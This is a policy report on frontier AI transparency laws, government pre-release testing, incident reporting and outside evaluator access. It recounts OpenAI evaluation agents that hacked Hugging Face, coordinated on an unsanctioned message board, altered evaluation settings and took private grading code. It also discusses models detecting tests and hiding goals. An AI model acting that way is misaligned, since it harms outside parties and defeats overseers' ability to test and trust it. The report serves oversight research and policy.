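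Illinois became the third American state with such a law on July 6, 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single out its requirement that developers hire an independent auditor each year to check their compliance. California's legislators considered requiring yearly audits from 2030 but dropped the proposal. The Illinois law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its requirements on frameworks and audits begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

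### Companies judge their own redactions

In California and New York, a redaction must be "necessary" for one of the listed reasons. The company has to keep the original for five years, but it does not have to show it to anyone. It also has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, but only to the extent that the reasons for redacting allow. The description can therefore be vague, and a reader might learn only that a passage contained trade secrets.

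Each state's attorney general could sue over an unnecessary redaction, but would first need a reason to suspect one. Nobody else can enforce either law's publication rules, and New York's law expressly bars private lawsuits based on them. Neither state routinely reviews redactions, as Hattingh proposed. In the EU, the AI Office holds the complete documents, so an official can at least compare them with the published version.

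Omission may be a bigger problem than redaction. The model reports consist of summaries, and a company can leave an awkward result out of a summary without redacting anything. Developers already responded to California's training data law, AB 2013, in general terms that revealed nothing. If companies had to list every test they ran, with either the result or a reason for withholding it, the list would reveal omissions and expose few trade secrets.

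New York has more room to tighten its rules without new legislation. Its new oversight office may consider requiring companies to file their frameworks with the state or to publish information after an incident. The office is still very small and made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

### Models that only the company uses

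A developer must publish a report on a model only when it makes the model available to a third party, and giving an evaluator access for testing doesn't count. The public may therefore never learn about a model that only the company's own staff use. The framework must cover risks from internal use in general, but it need not mention any particular internal model.

State officials learn somewhat more, because large developers must send them a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months. Neither California nor New York specifies what such an assessment should examine. California lets the company set a different schedule if it is reasonable, while New York's office has to agree to the change. Under the EU code, the full model report is due around the time of release, so a company may not have to write one for a model it never releases.

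In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) count a model as internally deployed if it does privileged work, such as doing AI research, generating training data, testing other models or maintaining the company's infrastructure. A model counts even if customers can also use it. This avoids a loophole, since the same model can be harmless as a chatbot but risky when it edits the code that trains its successor.

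They would have companies report on the capabilities of these models, what the company uses them for, the safeguards around them and the rules for staff. Of the fifteen questions in their scheme, they give priority to four that they think would tell outsiders a lot at little cost:

- What worrying behaviour does the company monitor for, and how does it plan to respond?
- Broadly, how do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models?
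- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process for frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

A company would answer every 90 days, or sooner if its use of the models changed significantly. The public would get a high-level version, and regulators or trusted evaluators would get a fuller one.

Charnock and colleagues consider commercial and security objections to disclosure. Figures on how a company divides its compute could reveal a new training run to rivals well before release, and could push them to speed up their own internal research. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving rough or normalised figures, or disclosing the figures only to the regulator. A detailed account of the monitoring could help an intruder evade it, or help a model that is pursuing goals its developer did not intend. They would share such details only through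 secure channels. They accept that no format can remove the risk of embarrassment, for instance if a company has to disclose that hardly anyone reviews what its models do.

This is a sensible way to divide the information, and it may even protect commercial secrets more than necessary, because Anthropic already publishes figures on its compute allocation. Anthropic warns that these figures would probably change if companies coordinated to slow down, so regular reports would be more useful than a single one.

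The proposal does less to ensure that reports are accurate. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't easily verify a report on systems they can't see, but expect little deception because published frameworks create a written record. A written record deters lies only if someone can later discover the truth, and the company keeps most of the evidence about its internal models. An honest but careless underestimate of risk might not break the law.

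### How compute thresholds miss frontier models

Legislators used compute to define frontier models because developers can estimate it before training starts and, for years, more compute reliably produced a more capable model. The California and New York laws both apply when the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning total more than 10^26 operations.

Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below that line, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong thread, relays Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so the models were below the line even on the states' broad way of counting. Commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement doesn't rule out Anthropic's largest models having been above it.

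The laws probably still apply to Anthropic in part. A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a single model above the threshold, even if it never releases that model. But most of the duties apply only to particular models. For a Claude model below the threshold, Anthropic would not have to publish a transparency report, and the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk would not cover that model. Under SB 53, companies are "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents with such models. Anthropic publishes detailed reports on its models anyway, and nothing in the disclosure suggests that it kept training runs small to avoid regulation. But a company less willing to publish could also use good algorithms to stay below the threshold, and it would then avoid these duties.

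The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American one, so a model trained with half of 10^26 operations would exceed it but fall outside the American laws. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or reach. This makes the law less predictable for developers, but it lets officials respond when a model turns out to be more capable than expected from its compute.

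Some other measure might work better than compute. The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published late in 2026 track the quality of the raw model more directly. But Kaplan notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a threshold based on loss could miss much of what makes a model dangerous. Capability tests come closer to measuring that danger, but the developer would not know whether the law applied until it had built the model.

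Another weakness of all these measures is that the company does the measuring. A regulator relying on public estimates of Anthropic's compute would have misjudged which models the law covered. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The department has to consider whether outsiders could check if a model is covered, which the current threshold makes very difficult.

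### Would a reporting duty have exposed the OpenAI incidents?

In July 2026 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers on July 19, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to a company account that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November in his newsletter *AI #195*.

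SB 53's reporting duty had been in force for half a year. Yet the state took the view that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold, as Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or removes them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury;
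- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk here means a risk of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Agents outside their developer's control carried out the cyberattack on Hugging Face, which is close to what the legislators had in mind, but the attack injured nobody. Only the fourth category seems like it could have applied. It excludes tests designed to provoke deception, though a test of hacking skill probably isn't one. Officials would still have needed evidence that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

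SB 53 therefore let OpenAI decide when to disclose the attack and how much to say. New York's 72-hour deadline would not have applied either, because the RAISE Act defines incidents in the same four ways. The EU code is broader and makes a serious cybersecurity breach reportable within five days even if nobody is hurt, although it is less clear whether the code would cover an unreleased research model.

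Even a broader duty in California would mostly have informed officials rather than the public. SB 53 and the RAISE Act exempt incident reports from public records requests. California will publish only anonymised and aggregated information about incidents, in yearly reports that begin in 2027, and New York's yearly reports begin in 2028. Readers might not recognise the Hugging Face attack in such a report. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that members of the public will be able to report incidents to New York, but most people can't see what happens inside a company.

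A legal duty to disclose would have mattered more for the July 19 incident than for the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face could detect the attack on its own systems and tell others about it, but the July 19 incident took place on OpenAI's computers and had no outside victim. Without a law that covers such incidents, officials learn of them only if the company or one of its employees chooses to disclose them.

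California's legislators justified the secrecy by arguing that publication might endanger people or hamper the response to an incident. That argument is persuasive until the company fixes the flaw and much weaker afterwards, but the exemption from public records law has no end date. Publishing each report after a fixed delay, with any working method of attack removed, would satisfy the security concern. The remaining harm to the company would mostly be to its reputation.

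In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Pho that Newsom should have signed the earlier bill. The July attack fits SB 1047's reporting criteria much better. That bill would have required a report within 72 hours when a model acted autonomously without a user's request, or when a company's controls critically failed, if the event demonstrably raised the risk of a catastrophe.

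Under a wider definition, companies would report many minor failures, and a small office could miss the serious ones. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, treats how to sort incident reports as one of the main choices California has yet to make. It says the state should make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. States could also share what they learn. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests using a secure platform that financial regulators already have.

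### Federal bills and the override of state law

AI companies have asked Congress for one national transparency rule in place of several state ones. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which members of both parties introduced in March 2026, would have the Federal Trade Commission decide what developers of the largest models must publish about training and testing. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) quotes the bill's lead Democratic sponsor, Don Beyer, as saying that companies should not have to give away "their secret sauce".

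Supporters include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which expects public comparison to make companies compete on safety. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the commission, thinks companies may distrust an agency that critics accuse of politicisation. Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, which also published Kokotajlo and Ball's proposal, objects that the bill would mainly create new grounds for lawsuits.

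Levine has a point about training data, though he is defending companies against legal claims rather than against competitors or attackers. His point applies much less to the results of safety tests, and it would mostly not apply to Kokotajlo and Ball's measures, which did not include training data.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft AI safety bill in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic conceded that the passage on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

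The case for overriding state law depends on how much the states differ. Levi and colleagues describe an "emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice. The second view seems more accurate for the publication requirements, because California and New York use the same thresholds and require developers to publish nearly the same information. A company that meets New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents also meets California's. Congress could remove the remaining differences by adopting the strictest version of each duty. If it overrode the state laws and set weaker duties, the public would lose Illinois's audits and New York's power to demand more disclosure.

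California and New York laws already let each state accept a federal rule on incident reporting that is at least as strict as its own. Once a state does so, a developer that follows the federal rule complies with state law. New York would still require a copy of every report at the same time as federal authorities receive it. California has no such requirement, so its officials could stop learning about incidents that companies now have to report to them.

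## Government testing of unreleased models, and who oversees the government

Under California's and New York's transparency laws, state officials mostly read what companies write about their models. Since 2024, federal officials have tested some models themselves before release, under voluntary agreements with the companies. In June 2026, President Trump gave national security agencies the leading role.

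### How the American review works

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The text, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a process with four steps:

1. The agencies measure how good AI models are at hacking, using classified tests, and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
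2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building will be covered. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The aim is to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals, banks and utilities, before attackers have similar tools.

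The 30 days end when the trusted partners get access, though PPC Land describes them as ending with public release. The order sets no limit on how long the public waits after that. Gizmodo reported that an earlier draft gave the government 90 days.

The review covers only hacking, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking. Under the order, the three lead agencies need only consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency whose AI centre had been doing the government's testing. People familiar with the matter told the *Wall Street Journal* that some officials believe a new group is getting work the centre already did.

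The order doesn't set out what happens after a bad result. It creates no power to block a release and expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. Just Security points out that Trump could not have lawfully imposed one unless an existing statute allowed it or Congress passed a new law. Under the order, officials can only tell the developer what they found and ask it to wait or add safeguards.

### The Anthropic withdrawal and the GPT-5.6 delay

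In practice the government had a stronger tool, export controls. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department placed them on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos that the public could use. The Brennan Center (2026) calls this a "chaotic" ban on foreign users. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone, probably because a company that sells access online can't easily tell which users are foreign. They became available again on July 1. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that customers who depended on the models had no warning and no way to know when access would return.

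OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26, but only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said it was acting at the government's request, in a statement quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, reported that OpenAI complied but objected to making this kind of government vetting of early access permanent. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

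Both interventions happened before the framework existed, so neither followed its rules. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, sees them as the start of a licensing system. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview. A White House official denied this to CNBC, which reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials had also begun to decide which organisations get early access. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves.

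A company that has watched a competitor lose its best models for 19 days has good reason to treat a government request as an order, although two cases don't prove that the government will approve every future release. The controls on Mythos may have been justified, as the Center for American Progress concedes, but outsiders can't tell because the government has not published criteria for judging them.

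### Why the government keeps the framework secret

The White House announced in early August that it had finished the framework on time, but it would not disclose the contents or say who had seen them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework, so many people had expected to read it. An official told reporters that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

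Fortune (2026) cites reports that the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present national security risks. Smaller laboratories worry that customers will prefer "government-approved" models from the few companies that officials briefed. Semafor reported that more than two dozen groups from the left and right have asked the White House to publish the framework.

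Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on September 1. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, says the group also wanted the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the process. The government first sent 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The group then narrowed its request. On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, despite what The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes as a September agreement with the group. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's list of those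 records.

| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged advice and deliberation |
| A draft executive order from May, which discusses legal authority | 7 | Privileged advice and deliberation |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners were cleared | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential commercial information |

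The national security argument for secrecy is strongest for the tests themselves. A foreign government that knew them would learn which attacks the NSA worries about most, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. The argument is much weaker for the procedure, such as how long a review can last or how a company can object. De Mooy points out that thresholds in export rules, such as the length of encryption keys, have long been public, while officials kept their methods of assessment classified. The national security exemption also covers only properly classified information, and the official's remark in August suggested that at least part of the framework was not classified. The government says it cannot separate out any part it could release. No court seems to have ruled on this yet.

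The government's commercial argument covers the names of the trusted partners, which it says it drew from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. Companies usually keep such lists private, so the claim may well succeed under the Supreme Court's *Argus Leader* decision. But officials help choose who gets a powerful hacking tool first, which is a government decision. De Mooy puts the number of approved organisations at about 100. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of one political party's national committee getting early access before an election while the other party's does not. Nobody has alleged that this happened, but the public would not find out if it did.

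The administration said, in a statement quoted by PBS, that it would not oversee all new models because doing so would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". That concern supports reviewing few models, but not keeping the rules for those few secret, since a developer that cannot read the rules is likely to be more cautious.

### The NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre

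The NSA knows more about hacking than any civilian agency and can compare a model's abilities with classified ones. But it is part of the Department of War, so a review in which the NSA's director makes the main decision isn't civilian oversight, even though the Treasury and CISA take part. The agency's two jobs, protecting American systems and breaking into foreign ones, can also conflict, and a model that finds unknown flaws is useful for both.

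The civilian alternative is NIST's testing centre, which began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart tested unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI and published reports on them. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

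The centre's position weakened during 2026. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started, partly out of hostility to his former employer, Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In May the Commerce Department deleted a web page about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June officials, including the White House's National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models.

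In October, Reuters relayed a report that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and the science adviser, Michael Kratsios (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). On November 8, the Associated Press reported that, according to two former officials, the administration had asked officials at the centre to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). The centre had no permanent director, and its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

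Critics fear that political staff could change or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Both could happen. Informal reporting is a particular problem because it leaves no clear record of who told whom to change what. The evidence so far comes from anonymous sources.

The centre has continued to publish some research, although the Associated Press also wrote that it had stopped. NIST still lists new draft guidance on evaluation and on handling incidents during training. On July 8, a month after the reported order to stop, the centre published CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese open-weight model. The report compared the model's hacking ability with that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The restriction therefore seems to fall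 mainly on American companies' models. Anyone can download and test GLM-5.2, so the public needs a government report on it less than it needs reports on models it can't download.

### Civilian control and secrecy in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946

After the Second World War, Congress transferred the US atomic bomb programme from the army to civilian control without opening it to the public. The War Department had backed a bill that would have let serving officers help run the programme's successor, but many of the programme's scientists campaigned against the bill. Congress instead passed a rival bill by Senator Brien McMahon, which became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. On January 1, 1947, the army handed the programme's laboratories, factories and materials to the Atomic Energy Commission, led by five civilians.

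The same law created a new category of secret, "restricted data", which covered all information about making atomic weapons, producing the material for them or using that material to generate power. This information was secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside government, until the Commission cleared it for publication. McMahon's original bill had been more open, with a section called "Dissemination of Information". After news broke in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, Congress rewrote the section and renamed it "Control of Information".

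The civilian Commission then used secrecy to protect itself as well as the country. In a 1947 memo, which a presidential committee made public in the 1990s, an official told staff to withhold documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". Fear of lawsuits is also one reason AI companies withhold information about risks.

The Act set up a congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which the Commission had to keep "fully and currently informed". Its members had access to information withheld from the public, but over the years they became champions of the nuclear industry more than critics of it. In 1974 Congress decided to split up the Commission, largely because the Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress abolished the committee in 1977.

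The comparison is limited because the government built the bomb and owned all the material, whereas private companies build AI models and sell them to the public. Applying "restricted data" rules to AI would therefore restrict much more private research and speech. The atomic law raised the same problem in 1979, when the government used it to get a court order stopping a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that a journalist had pieced together mostly from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper had printed similar information. Still, the history suggests that moving AI testing from the NSA to a civilian agency would not be enough, and that the new agency would also need a duty to publish.

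### Cryptographic weaknesses that companies reported only to governments

AI companies and governments began to face a similar problem in late 2026 over cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments, private messages and state secrets. On November 30 Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), found that the attack does not break the American standards built on lattices.

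Other findings remain secret. OpenAI and Anthropic discovered weaknesses in cryptography now in use and told the US government, but the public doesn't know which systems are weak or how weak they are. That week American officials urged organisations to switch to newer systems faster, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency described these discoveries as separate from Anthropic's papers.

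The *New York Times* reported in early December that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated December 5, did not announce a pause. The companies wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

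There is a good security reason to withhold the method, and commercial reasons matter little. A researcher who finds an ordinary software flaw tells the maker, waits for a fix and then publishes. But a weak cipher may be built into browsers, bank cards and government systems worldwide, and replacing it can take years. Publication would help attackers during that time, including any who have stored intercepted messages hoping to read them later.

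Secrecy also causes problems. Organisations have to pay for a hurried switch without knowing how urgent it is, and independent cryptographers can't check whether the replacements share the weakness. The NSA's request also raises the conflict between its two jobs, securing communications and spying, because a weakness known only to it and a few companies is valuable for spying. Nobody has shown that this motivated the request.

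The NSA has been in a similar position before. By 1974, IBM engineers had discovered a powerful way of attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. They designed the American Data Encryption Standard to resist it and, after talks with the NSA, kept the method secret, as the IBM researcher Don Coppersmith disclosed in 1994. The design protected the standard's users without their knowing why, but users of other ciphers remained vulnerable. Academics rediscovered the method around 1990 and soon used it to break several of those ciphers.

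That secret lasted about sixteen years. A similar secret would probably not last as long today, because developers in several countries have models that can do mathematical research. Shafi Goldwasser, one of the founders of modern cryptography, makes a similar argument in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She wants researchers to disclose weaknesses carefully but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

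Her position would allow companies to first name the affected systems and say how urgently users should replace them, then publish the attack method on a fixed later date. Choosing who sets that date is difficult. The companies might want it early to claim credit, or late to avoid blame, and the NSA may prefer that the method is never published. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, has less of a stake in the timing, but it would need to see the findings and be free to disagree with the NSA in public.

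### What British and European officials may see

The UK AI Security Institute has more testing experience and money than its American counterpart, but it has no legal power over companies. The EU's AI Office has legal powers, though it has only recently been able to enforce them with fines.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead body | NSA, with the Treasury and CISA | AI Security Institute, part of a government ministry | AI Office, part of the European Commission |
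| Basis for access | Voluntary framework, with export controls in the background | Voluntary agreements | AI Act |
| What officials may see | Covered models for up to 30 days before trusted partners | What each company agrees to, including some unreleased models | Documents, the model and its source code, on request |
| Power to stop a release | None in the order; export controls in practice | None | Can restrict or withdraw a model on the EU market |
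| What they publish | No framework, criteria or results | Research, testing tools and selected results | A list of models with systemic risk; little about individual companies |

The British institute depends on companies' goodwill for access to their models, so it has to be careful about what it publishes. A company that dislikes a report can refuse access next time, and the public might not hear about it. In May 2024 the institute published test results for five models identified only by colours, so readers could not tell whose they were. It has also published results for named models, including in joint reports with its American counterpart.

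The AI Office can demand documents from a developer and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. But the AI Act obliges officials to protect trade secrets, so they keep most of what they learn confidential. Their powers also mainly cover models that companies put on the European market. They have to negotiate for early access to other models. The Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic over Mythos on June 1, a day before Trump signed his order.

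American secrecy may affect these bodies too. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the US framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's institute could lose early access to the models it most needs to test. British officials might then be unable to act as a partial check on American officials, whose assessments the public can't read.

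### Possible checks on the government

De Mooy accepts that governments should review dangerous models before release, and her proposals would reveal few secrets. The government would publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review and the standard of evidence. Each review would have a time limit and end in one of a few defined outcomes. The government would give written reasons for its decision, which the developer could appeal. If time ran out, the company could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power to stop it. The government would also publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed and how the reviews ended.

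Allowing release by default is the riskiest part, since testers might find something alarming on the last day. The legal exception is meant for that case, but it works only if Congress has granted a suitable power. Export controls are a poor substitute because they target foreign access, and a dangerous model may be just as dangerous when Americans use it.

Legislators from both parties have started questioning the government about its testing centre. Senator Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and Kratsios in a letter to let the centre publish its research where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the Commerce Department to justify removing the centre's directors and blocking its reports. Officials can ignore letters more easily than a legal duty to report. Some bills in Congress would create such a duty for serious incidents, and a committee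 with access to classified material could examine the tests themselves. That committee would need members willing to criticise what they saw, which the atomic energy committee often lacked.

Courts have a limited ability to check the government here. The executive order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export control decisions from the usual judicial review of agency action. Anthropic could still have raised constitutional claims or argued that the department had exceeded its powers, but a trial could easily have outlasted the 19-day ban. The Center for American Progress therefore wants Congress to guarantee access to the courts in any law that lets the president restrict a model. In the Protect Democracy case, however, a judge can read the withheld records in private and decide whether the government's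 reasons justify withholding them.

Inspectors general investigate misconduct inside federal agencies and report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. De Mooy proposes that officials notify one if the reviewing agencies fail to publish what they should. The NSA and the Commerce Department each have an inspector general with access to internal records. Trump's dismissal of more than a dozen inspectors general across the government in January 2025 showed that their independence is limited. The White House has no inspector general, so officials who move there from the testing centre would no longer be subject to this oversight.

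## Outside evaluators inside AI companies: access and the right to publish

American officials publish little about the AI models they test, so the public depends heavily on private evaluators, many of them small nonprofits such as METR and Transluce. These groups used to study models mostly from outside the companies. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit some of them as embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access to its systems and staff. Embedded evaluators need permission both to examine those systems and to publish what they find.

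### What an evaluator can learn at each depth of access

An evaluator who can only query a finished model can prove that the model has a dangerous ability by getting it to use that ability once. Proving that a model lacks an ability is much harder, since a failed attempt may only mean that the evaluator asked in the wrong way or that the model recognised the test. Deeper access reduces these doubts and lets the evaluator study the company as well as the model.

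| What the evaluator can examine | What this can show | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The finished model, through the ordinary interface | Some of what the model can do, and how well its safeguards hold up | Whether a failed test means that the ability is absent |
| The model's raw reasoning | Whether the model suspected a test or planned to deceive | Whether the written reasoning is complete |
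| Weights and internal activity | What the model can do without its safeguards; some signs of lying | How the model came to behave as it does |
| Training records and earlier versions | What behaviour the company rewarded, and when a problem first appeared | How the model behaves in daily work |
| Logs of internal use and monitoring | Whether models broke rules, and whether anyone noticed | What the logs failed to record |
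| Staff and records of decisions | Whether the company follows its own procedures | What people choose not to mention |

Every level of access carries a commercial risk. Rivals can train their own models on answers they get through an ordinary interface. OpenAI has hidden its models' raw reasoning from users since 2024, partly to keep a competitive advantage. Training records contain algorithmic secrets.

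Evaluators want the deeper levels of access because testing a model just before release can miss the worst problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. A model can do serious harm while only the company's staff are using it, for instance by tampering with its successor. Many risks depend on company procedures, such as whether monitoring covers every internal use. Models may also notice that they are being tested. The problem behind the July attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version would have been too late. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

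Outside evaluators who visit a company's offices may still get only limited access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, kept to seven questions both sides had agreed on beforehand, and could not query the main model involved.

The best-known evidence that deeper access helps evaluators comes from a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, in which four teams tried to discover a hidden goal that colleagues had trained into a model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the goal, but one team's failure is weak evidence.

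Goyal and colleagues studied the question more systematically. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to play the part of the auditor. Then they varied how far into a model the probe could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was, which was their measure of the auditor's compute. They tried this on three tasks:

- **Fairness.** The probe estimated how far a model's average predictions differed between two groups of people, using 1,650 small models. More queries and a larger probe helped more than deeper access.
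- **Manipulation.** The probe judged whether a developer had reported a model's real answer or its answer to a different question, using 1,500 small models. Access was decisive, and the early layers of the model's calculation helped most.
- **Lies.** The probe judged whether replies from four large open-weight language models were lies. Seeing one internal layer gave most of the benefit. On kinds of lies that the probe had not trained on, more access did not always help, but more compute did.

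A company that refuses to show a model's internals could therefore offer more queries or computing power instead, and for some purposes the auditor would lose little. But nothing substituted well for access to the internals in the manipulation task, which matters most when the auditor distrusts the company. The probes were also tiny compared with what a real auditor would use, so the exact amounts of extra querying or computing power needed to make up for missing access probably won't carry over to frontier models. No number of queries could reveal whether the company had its monitoring switched on at a particular time in the past.

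In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's claims and assess the company as a whole. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers generally and AAL-2 soon for the leading ones.

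AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, so even very good auditors today have to assume some honesty from the company. Cryptographic checks might eventually reduce the need for this assumption. The levels are useful mainly to warn readers, who may otherwise assume that any "independent audit" is the strongest kind. The paper's many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so some of the people proposing the standard would also sell or perform the audits.

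Brundage and colleagues also suggest ways to protect secrets. A few auditors could read the most sensitive material on site under a stricter confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarise material that no outsider may see. The second idea is risky because an auditor would have to trust the summary, which the company's own model may well have written. They add that audit findings should expire when the facts behind them change. A report on a company's monitoring, for example, could be out of date within weeks.

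Access doesn't guarantee competence either. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the state of the science and evaluators' independence. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, argues that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Embedded work is especially hard to repeat. If a finding rests on confidential logs, other scientists can't repeat the analysis, and readers have to trust the evaluator instead of the company.

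### METR's early 2026 pilot

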